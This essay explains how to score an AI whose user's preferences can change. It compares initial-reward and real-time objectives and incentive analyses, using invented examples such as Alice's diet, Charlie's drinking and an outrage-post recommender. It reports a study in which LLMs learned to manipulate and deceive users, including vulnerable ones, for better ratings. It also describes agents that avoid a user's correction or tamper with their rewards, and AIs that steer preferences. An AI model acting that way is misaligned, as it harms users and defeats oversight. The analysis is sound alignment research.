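# Why an AI scored by a person's starting preferences is indifferent to how their later preferences turn out

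## Scoring an AI when the person's preferences can change

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. It usually uses a reward function, a rule that scores each thing a system does, with higher scores for what the person prefers. Designers fit the rule to someone's ratings, choices or instructions, then train the system to get as much reward as possible. Most methods treat the rule as fixed. But people's preferences change, sometimes within a conversation and almost always over years, and an assistant that someone consults every day may contribute to the change.

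The designer then has to decide whether to score the AI by the preferences the person had when they first set it to work or by the ones they have later. One option is to use the starting preferences for the whole interaction. The score then gives no independent weight to what the person later comes to want, or to whether they get it.

### States, policies and horizons

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the world is in some state s, which includes everything about the world that affects what can happen next. The AI takes an action a, and a transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the step a numerical score. A conversation is easy to model this way. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training chatbots over many turns, the state is the whole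 exchange so far, the action is the AI's next message, and the reward can stay at zero until the conversation reaches its outcome.

A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state the AI might meet. The horizon H is the number of steps whose rewards count. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over those H steps, and it can be very different for different values of H. With a horizon of one step, the AI takes whichever action scores best immediately. With a horizon of a hundred, it may do better to accept low rewards early in order to get higher ones later, and those early steps can include ones that change the person.

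### A model in which the person can change

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put a whole family of them in its place. Their Dynamic Reward MDP consists of five things, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩: the possible states of the world, the possible preference states of the person, the AI's possible actions, a transition function, and one reward function R_θ for each preference state θ. The transition function now reads

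T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

and gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next preference state together, given the present ones and what the AI does. The AI can therefore move the person as well as the world, and the person can also drift without any help from the AI. For chatbots this is a realistic worry. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so that a repeated request is weak evidence of a taste the user held all along.

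The preference state θ covers more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues call it a cognitive state and include in it anything that affects how the person rates what the AI does, such as beliefs and moods. They do so because they take a person's reward function at a given moment to be whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would return if someone ran it on the person at that moment, and current methods cannot cleanly separate what people want from what they believe or how hungry they are. Someone who turns down a second breakfast right after the first may thus count as having a new θ. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is odd to call this a change of preference, and they leave the reward-learning method to determine what counts as one. Some of what the model treats as preference change will therefore come from new information or a temporary condition such as tiredness.

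To say that an AI changed somebody, we also need to know how they would have turned out otherwise. For this comparison, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The natural preference path is the sequence of preferences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that the person would go through under that policy. Because chance affects how people develop, the path is strictly a probability distribution over such sequences. A policy influences the person's preferences if it leads to a different distribution.

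In practice, it can be hard to say what counts as an AI "doing nothing". A personal assistant can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. Studies of social media have used stand-ins such as a reverse chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news rather than clickbait as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a more recent formal treatment, also measures preference change against a baseline policy and adds that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. The "natural" changes that happen without the AI's influence aren't necessarily good either. A person whom the AI leaves alone is still affected by advertising, friends and bad luck, and may develop worse than they would with some help.

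### Two ways to add up the ratings

With several reward functions on hand, somebody has to choose which of them rates each step. The initial-reward score gives the whole job to the starting preference state:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

The real-time score has each step rated by the preference state the person is in at that step:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the same steps.

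The formulas differ in one subscript. If θ never changes, they give the same score, so the question does not come up in an ordinary MDP.

Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Should the assistant follow her first request or her new one?

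The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the ones here are invented to show the arithmetic. Each step is a week, and the horizon is ten weeks. Each week the assistant either holds firm, refusing to order fast food and encouraging Alice to eat well, or gives way, ordering the food and soothing her worries about her health. Alice starts out health-minded. Health-minded Alice rates holding firm at +5 and giving way at −5, while relaxed Alice rates holding firm at −5 and giving way at +10.

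Suppose first that the assistant has no effect on Alice's preferences, and that she becomes relaxed after week five for other reasons. For the first five weeks, refusing scores higher than ordering under both methods. After that, the initial-reward score still gives +5 for every refusal, because it still uses health-minded Alice's ratings, while the real-time score gives −5 for a refusal and +10 for an order.

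Now suppose she would stay health-minded if left alone, but one week of soothing makes her relaxed for good. Something similar happens in the paper's story, where an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction discovers that calming her concerns satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Under the real-time score, giving way from the first week loses 5 points in that week and then earns 10 points a week for nine weeks, for a total of 85, while holding firm throughout earns 50. Under the initial-reward score, giving way from the first week totals −50.

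| Situation | What the assistant does | Initial-reward score | Real-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice changes by herself after week 5 | Holds firm for all ten weeks | 50 | 0 |
| Alice changes by herself after week 5 | Holds firm for five weeks, then gives way | 0 | 75 |
| Alice changes only if soothed | Holds firm for all ten weeks | 50 | 50 |
| Alice changes only if soothed | Gives way from week 1 | −50 | 85 |

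So the scores can disagree even when the AI has no power over the person. When it does have that power, the real-time score can make using it worthwhile. With these numbers, soothing Alice is worthwhile only if the assistant plans for four weeks or more.

In neither version of the story is any policy best according to both Alices. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal for every preference state the person could reach. They treat the choice of score as a moral judgment that cannot be derived from the mathematics. They argue that the designer still has to make this judgment after counting θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it. If that function rates each step by the θ of that step, the designer has implicitly chosen the real-time score. Otherwise, the designer still has to choose which θ to use.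 They also prove that once the designer picks a score, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary MDP by storing the full history in the state.

The initial-reward score uses θ₀, Alice's preferences at the first step, for every step through the last. An AI that makes a new plan every week, and each time takes Alice's present preferences as the starting ones, will order her fast food as soon as her preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues treat this weekly updating of the starting preferences as a separate criterion.

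### Why designers are drawn to the starting preferences

In the second version of Alice's story, an AI can raise its total under the real-time score by making Alice easier to please, because a change in her changes the ratings of everything that follows. The initial-reward score doesn't use her later preferences, so making her easier to please adds nothing to the AI's score by itself. The AI therefore seems to have nothing to gain by changing her. Carroll and colleagues describe this as the motivating intuition behind the score, then argue that it is wrong as it stands, because an AI can still have reason to change people as a step toward something θ₀ rates highly.

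The idea predates its application to people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any of their own code, including the code that defines their reward. The paper illustrates the danger of an agent changing its own reward with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles determine whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent, and it can flip these settings by standing on the tiles. The designers want only diamonds, but an agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. Schmidhuber's remedy was to have the agent judge all its future steps by the reward function it has at the time of planning, k. The sum over future steps t of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) then becomes a sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The same change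 of subscript separates the real-time score from the initial-reward score, except that here k moves forward whenever the agent plans again.

The analogy between the grid world and Alice is limited. In the grid world, Θ is a setting inside the agent, and nobody has to live with a tile being worth −1, whereas the later Alice has to live with whatever the assistant does on her earlier self's behalf. The paper's guarantees also assume that the reward parameters do not directly affect the rest of the world. That may hold for a number in a program, but it clearly fails for a person, because her wants directly affect what she does next.

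A second attraction of the initial-reward score is that it doesn't require comparing one self's numbers with another's. The real-time score adds them together, as if 10 points from relaxed Alice were worth twice 5 points from health-minded Alice, and it is hard to say what would make that true. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the person rates inaction above influence in both preference states, but gives both options higher ratings after being influenced, 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. The real-time score is then highest when the AI influences the person at every step but the last, even though both selves prefer inaction.

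Experiments with language models give designers a further reason to distrust ratings that the AI can affect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with the rest. This is evidence about feedback more than about preferences, since a deceived user can press the thumbs-up button without wanting anything new. Still, commercial systems train on such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction, and warns that used alone it would mostly reward a positive tone. Cursor, which makes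 an AI coding tool, trains its model on users' responses to it and, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. Both systems are closer to the real-time score, because users give these ratings after the AI has already influenced them.

The training set-up that most resembles the initial-reward score has two stages. Designers first learn a reward model from a person's ratings, then freeze it and optimise an AI against it over long interactions. Carroll and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 under generous assumptions, including that giving the ratings does not change the person and that the AI can tell the person's state from the conversation. Without such assumptions, the reward model blends the preferences of many people at many moments and does not represent anyone's θ₀. They presented the long-interaction stage only as a plausible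 design, since standard training at the time scored one reply at a time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) still described typical training as based on preferences from single interactions. By late 2026, agents are being trained over long interactions. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train a simulated user, freeze it, and then train an agent through whole conversations with it. The simulated user can gradually shift its demands during a conversation, but the reward comes from a rule set by the task. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) also uses a fixed standard, with a second model checking each answer against written criteria. These systems have the fixed standard that the initial-reward score requires, but it is a task specification and not one person's starting preferences.

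## What the indifference consists of

Two histories get the same initial-reward score if the same person starts in the same preference state θ₀, the world goes through the same states, and the AI takes the same actions in both. The person's later preference states, θ₁, θ₂ and so on in one history and θ′₁, θ′₂ and so on in the other, can differ by any amount without changing the score.

The proof is short. In either history, step t adds R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) to the score. That rating has four inputs: the starting preference state, the state of the world before the step, the action, and the state of the world after it. All four are the same in both histories, so the terms match one by one, and

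U_IR(s₀, θ₀, a₀, s₁, θ₁, a₁, …) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = U_IR(s₀, θ₀, a₀, s₁, θ′₁, a₁, …).

The argument fails for the real-time score, because the rating added at step t comes from θₜ in one history and from θ′ₜ in the other. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a policy's expected score is an average over histories. If the score uses the person's starting preferences, their later preference states can affect that average only by changing how likely different sequences of states and actions are.

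### Ties and tiny gains

For a designer, the more useful case is a pair of different actions that score the same under θ₀, because the same actions in the same circumstances lead to different preferences only by luck. Suppose Alice's assistant can refuse her fast food either with an explanation or curtly, and she eats the same meals either way. Health-minded Alice rates both kinds of refusal at +5. Explanations keep her health-minded, but after five weeks of curt refusals she is resentful and rates each further refusal at −20. As before, the numbers are invented.

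| How the assistant refuses for ten weeks | Alice from week 6 | Initial-reward score | Real-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | Health-minded | 50 | 50 |
| Curtly | Resentful | 50 | −75 |
| Curtly, if health-minded Alice rates this at +5.01 | Resentful | 50.1 | −74.95 |

A program that maximises the initial-reward score may choose either of the policies that score 50. The choice will depend on something like a random draw or the order in which the program lists its options, not on Alice's resentment. Optimal policies also tie in some of Carroll and colleagues' own examples, and their table shows whichever tied policy looks least desirable.

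A designer could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the later self. The rule would rarely apply, because a learned reward model gives ratings with many decimal places, so two policies will hardly ever tie. In the last row of the table, health-minded Alice prefers curt refusals by a hundredth of a point a week, perhaps only because they are quicker to read. That difference decides the choice, and would do so even if resentful Alice rated each refusal at −2,000.

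Even a very small weight on the later ratings would make explanations score higher than curt refusals. Alice's own ratings for weeks six to ten add up to 25 with explanations and −100 with curt refusals, a difference of 125 points. Counted at a thousandth of their value, these ratings would favor explanations by 0.125 points, more than the 0.1 points that curtness gains. The initial-reward score gives them zero weight, so any gain under the starting preferences outweighs any loss under the later ones, however large.

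The AI may still take some account of how Alice's life goes. If she cries in the kitchen, her crying is part of the state of the world, and health-minded Alice may rate it badly, in which case it counts as much as she thought it should at the start. But if the designer has classed her distress as a mood, and so as part of θ, it counts for nothing. Carroll and colleagues note that any real application has to separate the person's cognitive state from the external state. Where the designer draws that line partly determines how much the score leaves out.

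### Two omissions

The initial-reward score assigns no value to what the person's preferences become or to whether those later preferences are met.

Suppose someone learning the piano gives two teaching methods the same rating. One would leave her devoted to a handful of pieces and the other curious about all kinds of music, and either way she would go on to play exactly what she wanted. She may still turn out better in one case than in the other, but an AI scored by her starting preferences would get the same score for both.

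The Alice who becomes relaxed after week five without the assistant causing it has a different complaint. There may be nothing wrong with her new preferences, but if the assistant goes on refusing, its score is just as high as if she still agreed with the refusals.

In the version in which the assistant soothes Alice, giving way from the first week scored −50. All of that comes from health-minded Alice's ratings of what the assistant did. None of it is a penalty for changing her, because her change of mind does not itself affect the total.

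Fixing one omission can leave the other in place or make matters worse. The real-time score counts whether present wants are met, but it can also reward the assistant for soothing Alice. A rule against moving Alice off her natural preference path would prevent the soothing, but it would not help her in the case where she changed by herself and kept being refused.

### When the AI's behaviour is indifferent too

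So far the indifference concerns what the score values. The AI's behaviour will be indifferent as well if the person's preferences have no effect on the rest of the world, so that the next state depends only on the present state and the action:

T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) = T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest expected rating by θ₀, which does not depend on the person's current preferences θ. The best result the AI can get from state s, V(s), therefore depends only on s. One step earlier, the AI maximises the rating of that step plus the expected V of the next state, and again θ does not appear. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the best actions in each state are the same whatever the person has come to want. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing the person's preferences, protecting them or finding out what they are.

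People do not meet this condition. A relaxed Alice, for example, may order a pizza on her own phone or delete the assistant. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the point for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. User preferences are among their main examples. They argue that leaving the delicate part out of the reward function is not enough, because incentives arise when it interacts with the rest of the world. In their test, which uses a diagram of causes and effects, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive over something only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to the reward. The initial-reward score removes the direct arrow from later preferences to reward but leaves the chain that runs through the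 person's behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with *Overcooked*, a video game in which a human and a robot make soup together. The human cares about the team's score and also about which job they do, with a weight of θ on putting onions in pots and 1 − θ on delivering plates. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1. Suppose the human starts at θ = 0, interested only in plates, and is about to drop an onion into a pot because it is on the way. That would bring θ to ½, and they would then want to spend more time on onions. The starting preferences reward plates and give nothing for onions in themselves, so a robot scored by them has a reason to block the human. The robot gets no reward for θ staying at 0, but it does get some for the plates the human then keeps delivering. Carroll and colleagues describe this case but don't simulate it. Since a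 finished soup is worth 25 points and a plate only one, blocking the human would raise the robot's score only if the team lost hardly any soup as a result.

The condition comes closest to holding when the person has little power over the outcomes scored under θ₀. For example, an AI running a pension fund that its client cannot touch for thirty years gains nothing by changing her opinions, so it will leave them alone. It will also keep buying the same shares after she comes to object to them.

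Farquhar and colleagues propose to remove the incentive by scoring each action as if the delicate state would develop as it would have without that action. The simplest version holds that state fixed at its present value, and they count training against a frozen model of someone's preferences as an example. If only the ratings are frozen, and the user in the AI's simulation behaves differently once her preferences change, the AI can still gain by changing them. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that having no incentive to control something is different from trying not to influence it or trying to keep it constant. An AI with no incentive to control Alice's preferences therefore has no reason to avoid changing them as a side effect.

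The invariance also requires that R_θ₀ rate only states of the world and actions. If it also took θₜ and θₜ₊₁ as inputs, two histories that differed only in later preferences could get different scores. Carroll and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation of their model, because it lets people express a view about being influenced only implicitly. Health-minded Alice can give a soothing message −5, since a message is an action, but she cannot rate having become someone who no longer worries. People do have preferences of this kind. *Constructive Alignment* counts wishes about which motives should govern one's conduct among the ordinary layers of human preference.

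### Uncertainty about the starting preferences

An AI that does not know θ₀ can look much more responsive to later selves than it is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes "direct learning" agents, which try to maximise an intended reward function they cannot observe and treat what the user tells them as evidence about it. In the paper's grid world of rocks and diamonds, a user can set the rewards to their intended values. A direct learning agent that trusts this user goes to them as soon as possible to find out what it should collect.

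Now suppose Alice asks for fast food in week seven, and her assistant is unsure what she wanted at the start (θ₀). It may conclude that she never cared about her health as much as it had assumed, and order the food. If it is confident that she has changed since then, her request carries little information about θ₀, and it will keep refusing. Her later preferences affect only the assistant's evidence about θ₀, not the score under any candidate θ₀. The paper warns that a direct learning agent with a wrong model of its evidence may dismiss a genuine correction, and that the incentive to learn more could lead an agent to interrogate the user forcefully.

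### Indifference by design

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe indifference that a designer creates on purpose, by altering an agent's reward so that the agent has no motive to make a particular event more or less likely. In their main example, a robot is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to whoever is wearing one. It loses points for wristband mistakes that human checkers catch and for bothering people about ID, and it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Since the checkers look at only one guest in a hundred, the robot does best by giving everybody a wristband. This earns it 0.99 points per guest on average, compared with about 0.5 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

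One proposed solution is to change the condition for the drinks reward from "has a wristband" to "would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". Whether a guest meets the condition then depends only on their age, which the robot cannot affect. The robot goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults.

Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods covers a planned switch from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the most it could still have got under R, minus what it now expects to get under R′. Before the switch it acts as if R would last to the end, and afterwards it pursues R′. They admit that the method is not stable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward.

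An assistant built this way would serve health-minded Alice until the switch and relaxed Alice after it, and would gain nothing by acting before the switch to make relaxed Alice easier to please. It would value meeting her later preferences but, by design, be indifferent to what they become. The initial-reward score places no value on meeting her later preferences, and it needs no correction to be indifferent to what they become, because it never uses relaxed Alice's ratings.

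### Current-reward-function optimisation

The initial-reward score is most similar to Schmidhuber's scheme, in which an agent judges all future steps by its present reward function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges changes to itself by its present utility function will not alter that function. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects, so in a tie it stays as it is. The initial-reward score has no similar rule that favours leaving a person's preferences unchanged in a tie.

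An agent may judge the future by its present reward function while expecting that function to change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes "realistic" agents, which account for such changes when predicting their own actions, from "ignorant" agents, which predict the future as if the changes could not happen. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes agents that consider time inconsistency from agents that ignore it. An agent is time-inconsistent if it changes course because its reward function has changed. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area for a while and later clear them out to make room for diamonds.

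An agent that considers that its reward function may change has a reason to protect the current one, because that keeps its future actions in line with its present aims. An agent that ignores this possibility plans as though its current function will never change, so it has no reason to prevent a change or to cause one. In the grid world, the reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent that considers time inconsistency avoids the user and collects rocks, while the one that ignores it takes its normal route, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

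The paper's guarantee for the ignoring agent requires the same two conditions as behavioural indifference toward a person. The reward function must not affect the state of the world, and it must rate only states of the world. For the agent that considers time inconsistency, the paper also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

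In the grid world, a changed reward function changes what the agent does later. Changes in Alice's preferences change what she does later, but whether they also change what the assistant does depends on how it plans. An assistant that keeps θ₀ for all ten weeks still applies health-minded Alice's ratings in week ten, so it has no inconsistency of its own to foresee. If it replans each week from her current preferences, the two variants differ. An assistant that considers time inconsistency has a reason to keep Alice health-minded, because it will start ordering fast food once she is relaxed. An assistant that ignores time inconsistency has no such reason, and Carroll and colleagues describe the initial-reward score with constant replanning as essentially identical to this variant.

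Designers may end up with one variant or the other without choosing it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* cites analyses suggesting that the choice of learning algorithm can determine which one they get. Some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually goes on to do, may naturally account for time inconsistency, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may naturally ignore it.

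## Preference change as a means and as a by-product

An AI may change what a person wants because the change raises its score, or as a by-product of doing something else that scores well. When the change is a means to a higher score, the AI has reason to look for another way to cause it if someone blocks the first. The AI gains nothing from a change that is only a by-product, but an indifferent score gives it no reason to avoid one either. The distinction matters in practice because designers know some ways to remove an AI's reason to change people's preferences, but an AI without that reason can still change them a great deal.

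### The path rule

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes, with an arrow from each node to any node it directly affects. One node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its score, and the others for the rest of the world. The arrows never form a loop, so a person's opinions before and after reading the news need separate nodes.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, who wants the students to do well in a test. Going online affects the test results directly and by changing how many students attend. To see whether attendance matters to the decision, we can ask how the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but they attended as if it were online. If the answer differs from their actual results, the lecturer has something to gain or lose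 through attendance.

The formal definition generalises this question. Let U be the total score, X the thing we are asking about, and d some alternative decision. U_{X_d} is the score if X takes the value it would have had under d, while the other effects of the agent's actual decision stay as they are. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative d for which

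E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages are conditional on what the agent has observed.

Carey and colleagues prove that an incentive to control X is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the score. If no path leads to X, the decision cannot affect X, so X_d is the same as X. If no path leads from X to the score, changing X does not change U. Student illness affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision cannot affect illness, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance but not illness.

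The rule is more useful for showing that an incentive is absent than for showing that one is present. When there is a path, some choice of numbers will produce an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds that the diagrams cannot show the relative strength of incentives, and that drawing them requires knowing what causes what.

These results apply to a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one. When an agent makes several decisions separately, its incentive at one may depend on what it does at another. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) gives the example of a lock with the combination 9-9, where setting the second digit to 9 is useful only if the first is right. The path rule can still rule out incentives when there are several decisions. If no path runs from a decision through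 X to the score, the agent has no incentive to control X at that decision, whatever it does at the others.

### Freezing a model of the user

Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a system that chooses posts for a user and gets a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so there is a path from the decision through the opinions to the score. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

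The designers' remedy is to train a separate model of the user's original opinions, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks that the frozen model predicts. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but the score doesn't depend on those opinions. The initial-reward score likewise uses θ₀, the person's starting preferences, for all its ratings.

To see what this remedy changes, suppose a site shows a reader one post a week for ten weeks, and the posts are either all about gardening or all designed to outrage. Each gardening post has a 60% chance of being clicked. The table compares three readers who respond differently to outrage. All the figures are invented.

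| Reader's chance of clicking on an outrage post | Posts shown | Expected real clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires the taste: 40% in week 1, then 90% | Gardening | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Acquires the taste: 40% in week 1, then 90% | Outrage | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Already has the taste: 70% in week 1, then 90% | Gardening | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Already has the taste: 70% in week 1, then 90% | Outrage | 8.8 | 7.0 |
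| Burns out: 70% in week 1, then 20% for any post | Gardening | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Burns out: 70% in week 1, then 20% for any post | Outrage | 2.5 | 7.0 |

The frozen model works as intended for the reader who would acquire a taste for outrage posts. A system that counts real clicks shows her those posts, because the clicks gained once her taste changes make up for the clicks lost while it is changing. A system that uses the frozen model shows her gardening posts instead, and her tastes stay the same.

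The reader who already likes outrage posts gets them either way and ends up liking them more. Under the frozen model, this change adds nothing to the system's score, so it is purely a by-product. Carey describes a similar case, in which the videos that persuade a user are also the ones the user would have preferred to click on before being persuaded.

The reader who burns out is worse off with the frozen model. A system scored on real clicks has a direct incentive to keep her interested, because a burnt-out reader hardly clicks on anything. The designers cut the arrow to prevent manipulation, but this also removed that incentive. The system therefore keeps showing her outrage posts through week ten, and it predicts seven clicks when she will probably make two or three.

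A system scored by real clicks has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions of all three readers. For the reader who burns out, the system benefits from keeping her opinions as they are. An incentive to control someone's preferences can therefore be an incentive to keep them from changing.

A system can also have an incentive to change a reader's preferences without that change being the reason for what it does. Carey's test for this, subtractive intent, asks whether some alternative would do at least as well as the best policy if the best policy lost its effect on the reader's preferences. For the reader who acquires the taste for outrage, outrage posts would get only 4.0 clicks without the change in her, fewer than gardening posts, so the system shows them because they change her. For the reader who already has the taste, they would still get 7.0 clicks. The system gains 1.8 clicks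 from changing her, but it would show her the same posts if it could not change her.

A frozen model is hard to build from ordinary data. If designers fitted the model to ten weeks of clicks from the reader who acquires the taste for outrage, it would put her chance of clicking on outrage at 85%, and the system would go back to showing it to her. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict how the original user would respond, without the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it individually. Carey discusses a variant that rewards the system for the clicks a user would give after seeing only inert posts. Designers can't observe those clicks, because real users act on their actual preferences, so designers would have to infer them using further assumptions.

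### Impact incentives

Instrumental control incentives leave out by-products by design. Everitt and colleagues mention that every optimal policy may affect X in a particular way without there being an incentive of this kind on X. Carey's thesis adds a second concept, the impact incentive, to cover such cases. It compares the outcome with what would have happened under some baseline policy π′. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

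E[δ(W^π, W^π′)] > c,

where W^π is the value of W under policy π, δ is a measure of distance and c is a threshold. The definition does not ask whether the agent gains anything from the change.

The diagram rule for impact incentives is easier to satisfy than the one for instrumental control incentives. The decision must have a path to W and a path to the score, but these can be separate paths. If the decision cannot affect W, the distance from the baseline is always zero. If it cannot affect the score, every policy is optimal, including the baseline itself, for which the distance is zero. The frozen recommender has no instrumental control incentive on its readers' opinions, but it can have an impact incentive on them because the posts affect both the opinions and the predicted clicks. With gardening posts as the baseline, it has an impact incentive on the opinions of the reader who already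 likes outrage.

An impact incentive requires every optimal policy to have the effect, so an AI can have the effect without an impact incentive. Alice's assistant scores 50 whether it refuses her fast food curtly or with an explanation, so both policies are optimal. If explaining is the baseline, there is no impact incentive, because one of the optimal policies is the baseline. The assistant may still be curt and leave her resentful. An impact incentive appears if health-minded Alice rates curt refusals at 5.01, because only the curt policy is then optimal.

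Carroll and colleagues also count by-products. They say a score creates incentives for influence if every optimal policy influences the person's preferences. They always compare a policy with the inaction policy, and they count any difference, however small. They compare the distributions of preferences under the two policies, whereas Carey's definition compares what happens under each policy in the same circumstances. Suppose that without an assistant's influence, Alice would become relaxed if a friend moved in with her and stay health-minded otherwise, and that the friend has an even chance of moving in. The assistant makes her relaxed only if the friend does not move in, and keeps her health-minded if the friend does. Her chance of becoming relaxed is still one half, so Carroll and colleagues would find no influence, although the assistant has changed how she turns out in every case.

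To show how broadly they define incentives for influence, they imagine an AI rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. People's preferences play no part in this objective, but random behaviour may well change how those preferences would naturally develop. If it does, the AI has an incentive for influence by their definition. The definition depends on what successful optimisation brings about, regardless of whether the AI could have learned in training that changing people would help it. This makes it useful for warning a designer about harmful by-products. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because preventing changed preferences from affecting the score won't help if the AI was never raising its score that way.

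### Charlie's drinking target

One cut is enough for the frozen recommender because its readers' later opinions affect nothing else in its score. But in the *Overcooked* kitchen, the human's preferences also affected the score through the human's actions. Carroll and colleagues give another example of this, about dehydration, which they admit is rather implausible.

Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. His preference state θ is that target, so he starts at θ = 2, drinks one unit, and rates his situation at −1. An AI can do nothing, or it can make him anxious enough about dehydration to raise his target to three or four.

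If his target rises to three, he drinks two units, the amount he originally wanted. The starting Charlie, with θ = 2, rates this at 0, which is better than −1. The Charlie who now aims for three rates it at −5. He misses his target by one unit both before and after the change, so the drop from −1 to −5 reflects his new anxiety.

Over ten days, with the change taking effect on the second, the totals are:

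| What the AI does | Charlie's daily intake from day 2 | Initial-reward score | Real-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 unit | −10 | −10 |
| Raises his target to 3 | 2 units | −1 | −46 |

The score rates every day by θ = 2, so changes in Charlie's preferences don't affect the ratings. But there is still a path from the AI's persuasion to the score, through Charlie's target and the amount he drinks. If his target stayed at two despite the AI's persuasion, he would keep drinking one unit and the score would be lower. The AI therefore has an instrumental control incentive on his preferences, and it uses them to give his earlier self what he wanted.

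The burnt-out reader also ends up unhappy, but changes in her opinions don't affect the frozen recommender's score. A pill that prevented her burnout would not change what the recommender does, whereas a pill that kept Charlie's target at two would remove the AI's only way of getting him to drink more.

The version of the AI that replans from Charlie's present preferences does no better. When Charlie's target is three units, he wants to drink three, and the AI gets him to do so by raising his target to four. Carroll and colleagues list this as the optimal policy under θ = 3.

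### When removing the incentive does not stop the steering

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a different objection in 2021, directed at the recommender with the frozen model. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, an agent may systematically influence something it has no incentive to control if that thing is statistically linked to the agent's score. Two quantities are statistically linked, or have mutual information, when knowing one helps predict the other.

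Suppose the posts that give the reader a taste for outrage also teach her who is feuding with whom on the site. The designers hold her opinions fixed in the calculation, but they see no harm in her learning facts, so they let the predicted clicks depend on what she has learned. In the data, the two changes always occur together, so every reader who knows about the feuds also has the new opinions.

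The system now has to predict the clicks of a reader with her old opinions and her new knowledge, but its data include no such reader. If it has learned to attribute the extra clicks to the opinions, the remedy works. But attributing them to the knowledge fits the data just as well. If the system has learned to do that, it predicts a 90% chance of a click from week two onward, expects 8.5 clicks from outrage against 6.0 from gardening, and shows her the same posts as a system that aims to change her opinions.

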